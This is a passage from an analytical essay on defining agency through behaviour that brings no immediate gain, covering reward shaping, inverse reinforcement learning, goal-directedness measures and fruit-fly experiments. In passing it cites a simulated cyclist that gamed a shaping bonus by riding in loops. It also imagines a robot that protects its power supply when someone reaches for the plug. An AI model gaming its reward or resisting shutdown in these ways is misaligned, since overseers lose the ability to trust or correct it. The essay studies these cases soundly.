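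If "immediate" covered two rounds, gain would explain the program's pull, and the program would no longer count as an agent. But a round has no natural length. With a limit of one hour, a copy of the program that pulls an arm every month would be an agent, and a copy that pulls one every second would not. One could count rounds instead of hours, but a limit long enough to cover the program's gain would also cover much of what kittens do. A kitten that finds a mouse hole behind the refrigerator, for example, may benefit from it on its next visit.

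The program doesn't need much patience either. If the rounds go on forever and the program discounts later payoffs by a factor γ per round, trying B is better whenever

0.5 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) > 0.6/(1 − γ),

which holds for any γ above 1/3.

The criterion could instead count only exploration that can't bring a later gain. A program that pulls B when a single round is left loses 0.1 on average and can never use what it learns. This looks more like pure curiosity, but a program that picks arms at random will sometimes do the same.

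A researcher could tell useful exploration from random exploration by varying the number of rounds. A system that explores to use the information should stop trying B when only one round is left, while one that explores at random should carry on as before. The same test would work on an animal that could learn how many rounds to expect. But the short program also passes once someone adds the line "pull A if this is the last round". The test therefore identifies good optimisers, but the criterion was supposed to separate agents from simple optimisers.

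### Writing the delay out of the reward

The bandit example took the payoffs as given, but whether a gain is immediate also depends on how one writes the reward function. This problem is deeper because it affects every example, not only programs that explore.

Programmers often add extra rewards to help a system learn, a practice they call *reward shaping*. One program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal, but learned to ride in a loop that collected the bonus forever. According to Klassen's (2016) *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, extra rewards can't cause this problem if they are derived from a *potential*.

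A potential Φ gives each state a number, where a state is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the programmer adds the discounted potential of the new state and subtracts the potential of the old one:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

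The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. (This requires the final state to have a potential of 0 if the run ends, and the potentials to stay bounded if it doesn't.) Every policy's total from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount. A policy that was better than another under the old reward is still better under the new one, and a cyclist gains nothing extra by riding in loops.

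The potential can be almost anything, but one choice matters especially here. Write V\*(s) for the highest expected total that any policy can reach from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected total when the system takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. By definition,

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [r + γV\*(s′)]

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested V\* as a potential, according to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). With Φ = V\*, the expected reward for the very next step becomes

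expected value of [r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) is the value of the best action in s, so this difference is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A system that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will therefore do exactly as well as one that plans for its whole life.

Suppose a kitten can either eat a scrap worth 1 now or wait by a hole, which brings nothing now but lets it catch a mouse worth 10 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better, so the starting state has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The state beside the hole has a value of 10, and the state after the scrap has a value of 0. The reshaped reward is 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 for eating the scrap and 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 for waiting.

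| | Eat the scrap | Wait for the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward now | 1 | 0 |
| Original reward at the next step | 0 | 10 |
| Original discounted total | 1 | 9 |
| Reshaped reward now | −8 | 0 |
| Reshaped reward at the next step | 0 | 0 |
| Reshaped discounted total | −8 | 0 |

Under the original reward, a kitten that waits passes up an immediate gain, so its waiting counts towards the unexplained remainder. Under the reshaped reward, waiting brings the largest immediate gain, so nothing is left unexplained. The kitten does the same thing in both cases, and a far-sighted maximiser would rank all its policies in the same order under either reward.

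Someone might object that a reward of 0 is hardly a gain. But a system that looks one step ahead only compares its options, so one can add 10 to both and get 2 for the scrap and 10 for waiting without changing its choice. (Adding a constant to every step could change the choices of a far-sighted system if some of its actions end the run early.)

The same method removes the exploration from the bandit program. With ten rounds to go and B untested, the best expected total is 7.7. If the program pulls B and gets 1, the remaining nine rounds are worth 9, so the reshaped reward is 1 + 9 − 7.7 = 2.3. If it gets 0, the remaining rounds are worth 5.4 and the reshaped reward is −2.3, so the average for pulling B is 0. If it pulls A instead, it gets 0.6 and the remaining nine rounds, with B still untested, are worth 6.9, so the reshaped reward is −0.2. Trying B now brings the higher immediate reward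 on average, because the reshaped reward credits the gain from learning about B to the first pull, whereas the original reward spread it over the nine later rounds.

Potentials can also delay a gain. If a cat's only reward is 1 for eating, and the state just after a meal has a potential of −1/0.9 (about −1.11) while all other states have a potential of 0, the reward for eating becomes 1 − 1 = 0. At the next step the cat gets 1.11, which is worth 1 at the time of the meal. With more states to record how long ago the cat ate, the reward can be postponed by any number of steps. Even eating can then count as behaviour that brings no immediate gain.

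An obvious objection to the first trick is that writing the reshaped reward requires knowing V\*. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* raises this as an engineering problem, since using the optimal solution to help find the optimal solution is circular. It instead builds the potential from the learner's value estimates so far. For the argument about agency, though, the objection shows only that something must have looked ahead, and that need not have been the kitten. If the practice hypothesis is right, natural selection made pouncing pleasurable because of its later benefit, and the kitten's behaviour wouldn't reveal whether the foresight was its own.

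Engineers treat the delay as adjustable. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) use the idea of a *reward horizon* to explain why shaping speeds up learning. The horizon is roughly how far ahead a learner must look before its rewards indicate the right choice. On their account, a good shaping reward works by shortening the horizon. A researcher who classified systems by how far ahead they had to look would therefore be partly measuring the reward designer's skill.

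### Two demands on a definition

A mentor raised both sides of this problem with Kapelko, whose attempt to define agency by curiosity and empowerment came up earlier. Kapelko's working notes, *Joar questions*, contain the questions and his answers. The mentor asked whether a system that maximises a given reward function is guided by immediate or long-term concerns, and how much planning it needs. The mentor also pointed out that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a potential in the way just described, leaves all preferences between policies unchanged in every environment, suggested that these changes shouldn't affect a definition of agency, and asked whether they affected Kapelko's.

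No definition can meet both demands by looking at the reward function as written. The kitten's two rewards differ only by a potential, yet only one requires the kitten to look past the next step. A definition could instead use the shortest horizon among all equivalent ways of writing the reward, but in a known environment that horizon would always be one step.

Kapelko answers the first question by denying that planning is a reliable sign of agency. He notes that a system with a high discount factor may simply head for the nearest marker and ignore obstacles, so valuing the future is different from planning for it. He is right, and this counts against using the discount factor as a measure of foresight.

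His answer on invariance is weaker. He argues that a potential only adds a constant to the total, which is true from a given starting state, and that scaling the components of his function changes their balance but not their nature. But later in the same notes he calls a function agentic if it stays within a small distance ε of an ideal function at every point. If the ideal value at some point is 1 and ε is 0.1, a function with the value 1 there passes. Doubling that function gives 2, which fails, even though doubling a reward changes no preferences. He also describes agency as completely independent of the environment, but then says that his empowerment term depends completely on how the environment responds to actions.

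The mentor's list includes one more way of rewriting a reward, which works only when the environment stays fixed. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a cat catches a bird on one pounce in ten. Its reward could be 10 for each catch and 0 for each miss, or 1 for every pounce. Both rewards rank policies in the same order. But only one pounce in ten brings an immediate gain under the first, compared with every pounce under the second.

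### A reward for any behaviour

These changes do not alter the system's preferences. But an observer who sees only behaviour has far more freedom, because they can also choose which preferences to attribute to the system.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to describe every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. A reward that is 0 everywhere always qualifies, because no policy then does better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly and explains that Ng and Russell looked for rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from other policies.

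It is just as easy to find a reward that does separate them, such as the previous section's reward of 1 for whatever the system does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point with a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function (a score for whole histories instead of single steps) that favours exactly those twitches. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* includes the thermostat, the bandit problem and an agent that always twitches among its cases for testing definitions.

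Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the point into mathematics. They divide the explanation of a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward into action, including any mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to guess both. Three pairs fit every deterministic policy:

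- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this policy, with a reward of 0;
- a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the *lowest* immediate reward, with the second pair's reward made negative.

The second pair lets one describe any such behaviour as the pursuit of immediate gain. A kitten chasing a leaf, for example, gets a reward of 1 for each step of the chase. The unexplained remainder is then always empty, so nothing is an agent. Under the first pair, no action brings any gain, so everything a system does is remainder. This includes the thermostat's clicks, which only the further condition could then exclude. Unless the criterion limits which rewards are allowed, one can therefore choose a reward that gives whichever answer one wants.

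Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by program length, using Kolmogorov complexity. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward must produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above need only the policy and a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

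A sensible explanation of a person, by contrast, has to describe in detail how that person falls short of their aims. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Their formal result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

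Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a very good one who wants to lose. Reversing both the aim and the planner leaves the moves the same and hardly changes the length of the explanation.

Ronny Fernandez defends a more practical standard in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that the twitching robot maximises something, but argues that if it is a *good idea* for an observer to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that observer. The twitching robot fails this standard because nobody can write down its utility function without first knowing how it twitches, so the function predicts nothing new. Dennett ruled out his lectern for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's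 proof doesn't conflict with this standard, because it assumes an observer who already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also starts from the twitching creature, but argues that systems still face pressure to become goal-directed. Even if that is right, a claim about what systems tend to become doesn't help an observer decide what a particular series of twitches was for.

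### What a fixed list of gains repairs

Fixing the list of gains before anyone watches the animal, the defence considered in the previous section, works much better against these problems than against curiosity. If the only gain on the list is food, measured in calories when the animal swallows it, nobody can replace the kitten's reward with −8 and 0, because those numbers don't measure anything the kitten swallowed. The mouse brings its gain when the kitten eats it. The list also excludes a reward of 1 for each twitch and a reward of 0 for everything.

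The list has to come from outside the behaviour, for example from physiology or from what keeps members of the species alive. Armstrong and Mindermann call what an observer must add *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can deduce them from observation alone. They suggest that people can agree about each other's aims because they already share such assumptions. Even the claim that food is good for kittens is a normative assumption.

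Watching a system in several environments reduces the ambiguity further. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a general account of which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data, and why combining data from several tasks narrows the choice. For example, a far-sighted kitten and a kitten that looks one step ahead and follows the reshaped rewards behave identically while the mouse is there. Suppose the mouse has gone and both kittens know it. The far-sighted kitten eats the scrap, since 1 is better than nothing. The other still follows the old reshaped rewards, which give −8 for the scrap and 0 for waiting, so it goes on waiting by the empty hole.

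The same approach works on the twitching robot. Fernandez explains that Shah's robot just twitches, without wanting to twitch for as long as possible. A robot that did want to keep twitching might protect its power supply, so an observer could learn more by reaching for the plug and seeing how the robot responds than by watching it twitch for years.

Such experiments are limited because they assume that the system is one of a few plausible kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the system could be irrational in any way, observing it in more environments may not be enough to determine what it wants. For example, the kitten by the empty hole might care only about immediate gain, it might plan ahead but be stubborn, or it might like being near holes.

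Specifying exactly what counts as a gain makes the criterion definite, but a simple optimiser can still pass it. The bandit program's payoffs were fixed from the start, and everyone agrees about their size and timing. In the first round, B brings 0.5 on average and A brings 0.6, so the program gives up some immediate gain when it explores B.

### Looking inside the system

If a simple optimiser can meet a behavioural criterion, the difference between it and an agent may lie in how each produces its behaviour. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a system can try to do something and fail, and a record of its failures may fit another aim better than its own. Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that one wanted to fail. Kagan and colleagues give the example of a poker player who makes the best decisions and still loses because of the cards. They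 also object that definitions based on outward behaviour can't tell an agent from a good imitation of one.

Reading a program's code can show how it would behave in situations where it has not been observed. Consider two versions of the bandit program. The first always tries B once, as before. The second calculates the expected total for each plan and follows the better one. With the original payoffs and ten rounds, both do the same thing. If the payoff of A is raised to 0.9 and there are five rounds, trying B brings 0.5 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3 on average, while A alone brings 4.5. The first program still tries B, but the second does not.

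The second program compares plans by their expected results, which is more like what people mean by acting for a reason. But it is still a few lines of arithmetic, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. A test based on comparing plans needs a further requirement to exclude it, such as a model of the world that includes the system itself, or the ability to form plans that nobody listed beforehand. Such requirements may well be sensible, but they have nothing to do with whether the behaviour brings an immediate gain. A cat that planned its hunt would meet them, unlike a kitten that pounced by reflex.

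Kagan and colleagues propose a different internal condition, which they think researchers can measure. They sort systems into three classes by how each one turns what it receives, I, into what it does, R.

In Class I, the system passes its input on, perhaps larger or smaller and with some noise:

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α may change with time but not because of the input. Simple reflexes and even elaborate Rube Goldberg machines belong in this category.

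In Class II, the system changes its input in a way that nobody can simply reverse, and may keep a memory of earlier inputs, but the rule 𝒯 stays the same:

R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

Their main example is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. They suggest that some people with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing, may process visual information in this way.

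In Class III, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t

𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t)

Only systems in this class can be agents, according to Kagan and colleagues, although belonging to it isn't enough.

To show the difference, they simulated one system from each class, fed it a regular wave and plotted output against input. The Class I system gave the same fixed response each time. The ideal memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, because its output depended on earlier inputs. An adaptive memristor, with extra parts that adjusted its sensitivity to its own recent activity, traced a loop that drifted. When they raised the wave's frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz, the adaptive memristor's response grew stronger, while the ideal memristor's settled at a constant strength.

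The drift lets us tell that a system's response is changing without guessing at its goals, which is an advantage over most of the other proposals. But the classes are harder to apply than the simulations suggest. Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers use both names for a device that switches fully on or fully off. The thermostat they simulate switches on a timetable that doesn't depend on its input, so it is a timer. A thermostat with two switching temperatures has an internal state, which would put it in Class II. On their account, a thermostat in either class falls short of agency.

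The boundary between Classes II and III matters more, and the bandit program could fall on either side of it, depending on how it is described. As a fixed rule with a memory of the reward from B, the program is Class II. But it looks like Class III if its rule after the first round is described as "always B" or "always A", depending on what happened when it acted.

Any Class III system can be redescribed as Class II by counting its current rule 𝒯_t as part of its memory. The system then follows a fixed rule, because the way it uses that memory and the way 𝒢 updates it never change. Kagan and colleagues treat the changing quantity in the ideal memristor as an internal state. In the adaptive memristor, they treat two further changing quantities as parts of the rule, although fixed equations govern these as well. The extra quantities change more slowly, which may be a good practical reason to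 separate them, but the class then depends on how slowly something must change to count as part of the rule.

The false positives remain even if one accepts the boundary. An adaptive memristor reaches Class III, as Kagan and colleagues intend, and so would a more complex bandit program that kept revising how it learned from its payoffs. That program would still give up an immediate gain to explore, so it would pass both tests.

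### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches the more radical conclusion that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer must make first. The paper takes four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, treating adaptation and goals separately, and argues that each depends on such a choice.

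The first condition is that the system has a boundary. A person exploring with a stick might or might not include the stick within it, and a researcher studying a learning program might draw it around the whole neural network or only the last few layers. The second condition is that the system is the source of its own actions, and whether it meets this condition can depend on which causes the observer includes in the analysis.

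Abel and colleagues' argument about goals relies on the result that a reward of 0 fits every system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to dismiss these goals as meaningless. The last condition, adaptation, has the same ambiguity as the bandit program. A fixed rule that gives different actions in different states is adaptive only if a change of action is enough, without a change of rule.

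The gainless criterion fits this picture well. It requires four choices, from the list of gains to the condition on the remainder, which together are close to a frame. Whether the kitten and the thermostat count as agents depends on these choices.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so not objective. In this form, the objection goes too far. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but once the reference point is chosen, an observer can still get the speed wrong. Likewise, once somebody has fixed the payoffs and limited "immediate" to one round, it is a fact that the bandit program's first pull gives up 0.1 on average.

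Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer no mathematical definition of a frame, as they acknowledge, and leave open how to choose among frames. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't establish this. Two descriptions can both be possible without being equally good. An engineer has good reasons to call a stuck thermostat broken, even though it perfectly meets some goal. Some of their supporting claims are also limited to "many" systems, or to the existence of cases where the answer changes.

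Kagan and colleagues can't easily insist on an answer that doesn't depend on the observer, since their own classes require somebody to decide what belongs to the memory and what to the rule. A better reply to Abel and colleagues would be to look for verdicts that hold in every frame a researcher could reasonably defend. The verdict that a stone isn't an agent probably does. The verdict that the bandit program isn't an agent holds only if one rejects every frame in which giving up an immediate gain to explore is enough for agency, and the main reason to reject those frames is that they count the program as an agent.

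## Noise, malfunction and actions the objective leaves open

The bandit program gives up an immediate gain because the information may help it gain more later. Other systems give up an immediate gain without any later benefit, and some versions of the criterion count them as agents too. A system may act at random, malfunction, or have an objective that does not determine which action to take. An observer can easily mistake any of these for free behaviour.

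### Three mimics

Suppose a machine flips a coin to choose between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. This is *random action*, the purest case of noise, because the choice depends on neither the situation nor the consequences. Half of the pulls bring no gain, so the machine passes the bare criterion, which sets no further condition on behaviour that immediate gain doesn't explain. It also passes Azadi's requirement that the complexity of an agent's history keep growing, and no system with two levers could score higher on variety of action under the maximum occupancy principle. But the machine learns nothing from its pulls, and nothing suggests that it finds them rewarding, so it fails the tests for learning and play. It also fails Tahar's test for invention once an observer has seen it pull both levers.

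A *malfunction* can be much more regular. A bear in a small, empty cage may walk eight steps along the bars, swing its head, turn and walk back, for hours every day. Ethologists call such repeated, nearly unvarying movements *stereotypies*. The pacing brings the bear no food and no way out, so it passes the bare criterion. It also meets Burghardt's criterion of incomplete function. It fails his criterion of flexible repetition, because the route hardly changes, and probably his criterion of relaxation, because such a cage is stressful. The pacing would be harder to exclude if the route varied and the cage looked comfortable.

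Tahar's definition works less well for the bear. The first bear to pace like this causes its own movements and does something nobody has recorded in bears. Whether it counts as an inventor depends on whether the cage is part of the bear's environment or part of its own history. The same problem arose with the dog with the damaged inner ear.

Calling the bear's pacing a malfunction is also a judgement. The bear's legs and eyes work, and if pacing calms it, the pacing brings a gain. The bear may well be an agent for other reasons, but its pacing seems to be poor evidence of that.

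*Undefined behaviour* can occur without chance or a fault. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese at one end. If the cheese is equally likely to be at either end and the mouse can't tell which, left and right are equally good. If a program controls the mouse and settles ties by taking the first action on its list, "left", the mouse will go left every time. Someone who watched this a hundred times would probably guess that something on the left attracted the mouse.

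Whether this habit leaves a remainder depends on what it takes for a gain to explain an action. The chance of cheese explains why the mouse moves, but not why it moves left. If a gain explains an action only when it favours that action over the alternatives, every leftward move passes the bare criterion. The habit isn't play, since the mouse is looking for food in the ordinary way. The record of its moves is also very easy to compress. But if a programmer reorders the list, the mouse will start going right, which nobody has seen it do. The new behaviour would meet Tahar's condition of novelty, and only her condition on form could exclude it.

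### Why the coin comes first

Using the bare criterion to compare systems can give badly wrong results, as the two levers show. A greedy system always pulls the lever that gives the reward, a second system pulls the wrong lever one time in ten, and a third flips a coin. Immediate gain leaves 0%, 10% and 50% of their pulls unexplained, respectively. If a larger unexplained share meant more agency, the coin-flipper would rank first and the greedy system last.

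MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that reverses this order. They start from Dennett's idea that one may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what it does. Their *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* puts a number on how much it helps:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as the payoff from the levers.
2. For each average payoff that a system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of policies for systems that pursue the goal with different degrees of skill.
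3. Find the member of the family that best predicts the real system, and measure how much better it predicts than a guess that treats every action as equally likely.

If n is the number of actions and q(a) is the probability that a member of the family gives to the action a, the score for a single choice is

max over the family of the average of [log₂ q(a) − log₂(1/n)]

The average is over the actions that the real system takes. With two levers, each member of the family simply pulls the paying lever with some fixed probability q. If the real system pulls it with probability p, the score is the highest value of

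p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1

The best prediction is q = p. For the greedy system, p is 1, so the prediction is always right and the score is 1 bit. For the system that errs one time in ten, the first two terms are −0.137 and −0.332, so the score is about 0.53 bits. For the coin-flipper, they are −0.5 each, so the score is 0.

| System | Pulls that immediate gain leaves unexplained | Goal-directedness towards the payoff |
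|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 1 bit |
| Errs one time in ten | 10% | about 0.53 bits |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always pulls the wrong lever | 100% | 1 bit |

The last row is correct, because a system that avoids the payoff every time is as predictable from the payoff as one that always takes it. Neither record is likely to arise by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such a system a negative score.

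Doubling all the payoffs or adding a constant to them also leaves the score unchanged. The policies in the family choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where β represents the system's skill. β is 0 for the coin-flipper, about 2.2 for the system that errs one time in ten, and infinite for the greedy one. Doubling the payoffs halves the best-fitting β and leaves the predictions the same. The fixed distance from an ideal function in Kapelko's notes lacked this property.

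When every policy brings the same average payoff, the measure gives a score of 0 whatever the system does, because the most random policy is then the only member of the family. The mouse that always goes left therefore scores 0 for cheese, even though its behaviour is perfectly regular.

MacDermott and colleagues tested whether a random system might be pursuing a goal that nobody has thought of. In their simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares, a program has to get from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They made the program's moves increasingly random and had a neural network search for the goal, defined by where the program was, that best predicted those moves. Between the least and the most random versions, the scores for the real goal and for the best goal the network could find both fell by more than 99%. The random system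 therefore did not appear to be directed at anything, at least among the goals they could search.

They also varied how easy the goal was to reach. The program played optimally each time, but the score for the real goal fell by more than half when they widened the target from one square to three, then rose slightly with a fourth. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to reach the goal.

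### What a score of 0 can hide

The coin-flipper should score 0, but a playing kitten can score 0 too. Suppose a room has a bowl of food at one end and a leaf at the other, and a draught moves the leaf half the time. The kitten goes to the leaf whenever the leaf is moving and otherwise goes to the bowl.

An observer who tests only for food finds that the kitten goes to the food half the time. No policy that aims at food with some degree of skill predicts the kitten's choices better than a coin flip, so the kitten scores 0 bits. If the observer tests for catching a moving leaf, the score rises to 0.5 bits, because that goal predicts the kitten's choice when the leaf is moving but not when it is still. A goal that assigns a value of 1 to food and 2 to a moving leaf predicts every choice and gives the full 1 bit.

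A low score is therefore evidence only about the goals tested. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean that a system lacks it. Testing every possible goal wouldn't help, because if goals may concern the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest score, as the twitching robot did with a reward for its own twitches. The observer has to choose a set of goals wide enough to include leaves but narrow enough to exclude twitches for their own sake, which is the same problem as choosing the list of gains.

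One of their theorems makes the time limit on gain less of a problem, though. If all of a system's effects on a distant outcome pass through a nearer one, the system must score at least as high for the nearer outcome, provided the observer considers every way of valuing it. If the kitten chases leaves entirely for the sake of hunting better next year, and all the benefit passes through its skill next week, its behaviour must look at least as directed at next week's skill as at next year's hunting. A researcher could then find evidence of the goal without waiting a year, but would need to know which nearer outcome carries the benefit and how to measure it.

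### Flies in a blank surround

The coin-flipper is easy to dismiss because we have been told that it chooses by flipping a coin. With an animal, we have to find out whether its unexplained behaviour is noise. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to do this for fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*.

Researchers glued each fruit fly to a small copper hook and suspended it in the middle of a cylinder 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't turn, and a meter recorded how hard it tried to. In free flight, fruit flies keep fairly straight and then turn suddenly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. On the hook, attempted turns appear as short spikes of twisting force, and the researchers analysed the intervals between these spikes.

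There were three groups of 13 flies, and each fly flew for 30 minutes. One group faced a plain white wall, and nothing these flies did changed what they saw. The flies in the other two groups could rotate the wall by trying to turn. One of these groups saw a single black stripe and the other saw evenly spaced dashes.

The white wall is the most important condition because it gives the fly nothing new to sense. If a fly's brain only turns what it senses into movement and adds some noise, the fly should turn at random there. Turning can be random in several ways, so Maye and colleagues compared the flies with a series of increasingly complex random models.

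| Model | How it produces turns | How the flies differed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | At random, at a constant average rate | Their intervals were less random, with too many long ones |
| Cox process | At random, at a rate that itself varies at random | The order of their intervals mattered, while shuffling the model's made no clear difference |
| Branched Poisson process | Through a chain of random processes, each of which sets the rate of the next | Their intervals were linked over longer stretches, even when the model's links were nonlinear |

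The researchers then used half of each record to predict the other half. Nonlinear formulas, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, predicted better than linear ones. The improvement was slight for the intervals but clear for the raw record of twisting force. Maye and colleagues concluded that noise alone can't explain the turns, and that an unstable, nonlinear process in the fly's brain starts them. They regard this as a basis for real spontaneity, or "voluntariness", in flies.

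It is good evidence against pure noise. A later paper, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, returns to these experiments and also describes the flies' behaviour as low in randomness. Azadi expected an autonomous system's record to be hard to compress, but the flies' record is interesting for the opposite reason, that it has more pattern than a random one.

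But a pattern that isn't random can still come from something that isn't an agent. One of the researchers' own comparisons was the *logistic map*, a rule that turns one number into the next:

next x = 3.9x(1 − x)

Applying the formula 3.9x(1 − x) repeatedly, starting from x = 0.5, gives 0.975, 0.095, 0.336 and 0.869, and the values keep jumping about without settling. This one-line calculation shows the same improvement under nonlinear prediction as the flies do.

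Maye and colleagues might reply that the fly's brain needs more than a nonlinear rule. They simulated a fly with three linked nonlinear parts, one that starts turns and two that produce left and right turns. When they adjusted the simulation until its output looked like a real fly's, the nonlinear pattern disappeared. When they made it unstable, the pattern returned but the output no longer looked like a fly's. They infer that evolution has tuned the fly's brain to be unstable in the right way. That may be true, but it concerns how well the simulation matches a fly, and nobody proposes that the unstable simulation was an agent, even though it produced the pattern.

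The experiment also couldn't show whether the flies were trying to achieve anything by turning, because turning left or right in front of the white wall didn't change what they saw. Removing the consequences of turning was the right way to show that the turns came from inside the fly, but it also removed the evidence needed to tell whether the turns had a purpose.

The turns may also have brought some gain in a broader sense. Maye and colleagues assume that the flies were strongly motivated to escape. They point out that many short intervals and a few very long ones suit an animal searching for rare, scattered things, and that a female fly which turns unpredictably is harder for a male to catch. The flies were probably not relaxed either, so the turns would not qualify as play. Although their behaviour had structure and brought them nothing at the time, it may have been an ordinary search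 that the hook prevented from succeeding.

### Agent or device

A pattern might be better evidence if a goal explained it better than a mechanism did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They call a description of a system a *device* description if it states directly what the system does in each situation, and an *agent* description if it states a goal and derives the actions from it. The observer works out how probable the system's record would be under each kind of description, averaging over many descriptions of that kind. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

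probability of "agent" = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the record under the agent descriptions and D its probability under the device descriptions.

In Dennett's examples, a falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its whole path, whereas the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat falls near the boundary between device and agent, because the rule "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can pick good moves without looking ahead. This network is simpler to describe as an agent with the goal of winning at Go, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

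Suppose a system faces ten different situations once each, and in each it has two possible actions, one of which is better for a proposed goal. A device description with no earlier data on a situation can only give each action a probability of ½, so D is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The agent descriptions specify which action is better but not how often the system makes mistakes. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, A is 1/11 when all ten actions are correct, and the probability of "agent" is about 99%. If only five are correct, A falls to 1/2,772 and the probability of "agent" to about 27%.

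So attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does in situations it hasn't met before. The pacing bear would be a poor candidate by this test. Orseau and colleagues describe a device that moves along walls using a short table of rules, which determine its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last moved. A similar table would describe the bear without mentioning anything it wants.

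The method fails with the two levers, however, because the situation is always the same. A device description can therefore fit how often the system pulls the rewarded lever just as quickly as an agent description can. With the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use, A and D are exactly equal for every possible record, so the greedy system, the one that errs and the coin-flipper all stay at 50%. Kenton and colleagues object more generally that a goal can't shorten the description of a system with very few possible behaviours.

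Ties between equally good actions cause a different error. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent chooses among such actions with equal probability. If the mouse moves left ten times in a row when another direction is just as good, the probability of those moves is at most 1/1,024 for an agent, compared with 1/11 for a device that may have any fixed tendency to go left. The probability that the mouse is an agent then falls to about 1%, even if its program is excellent at finding cheese when one direction is better.

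Play poses the same difficulty as before, because the observer must supply the candidate goals. In Orseau and colleagues' grid-world experiments, these were four coloured balloons, so an animal that chased something else would look like a device. They allow an agent to change its goal partway through, as long as it does so rarely, which would help with a kitten that stops chasing the leaf and chases its own tail.

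The verdict also depends on how much weight the observer gives each description before watching the system. If every possible computer program counts as a device description, one of them contains a goal and instructions for pursuing it. A device description then needs to be longer than an agent description by at most the length of those instructions, which limits the advantage of describing a system by its goal. Penalising programs that take a long time to run restores the advantage, but may make everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They call their definition relative for reasons like these, and the choice of penalties can matter a good deal in close cases such as the thermostat.

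### Would it act differently?

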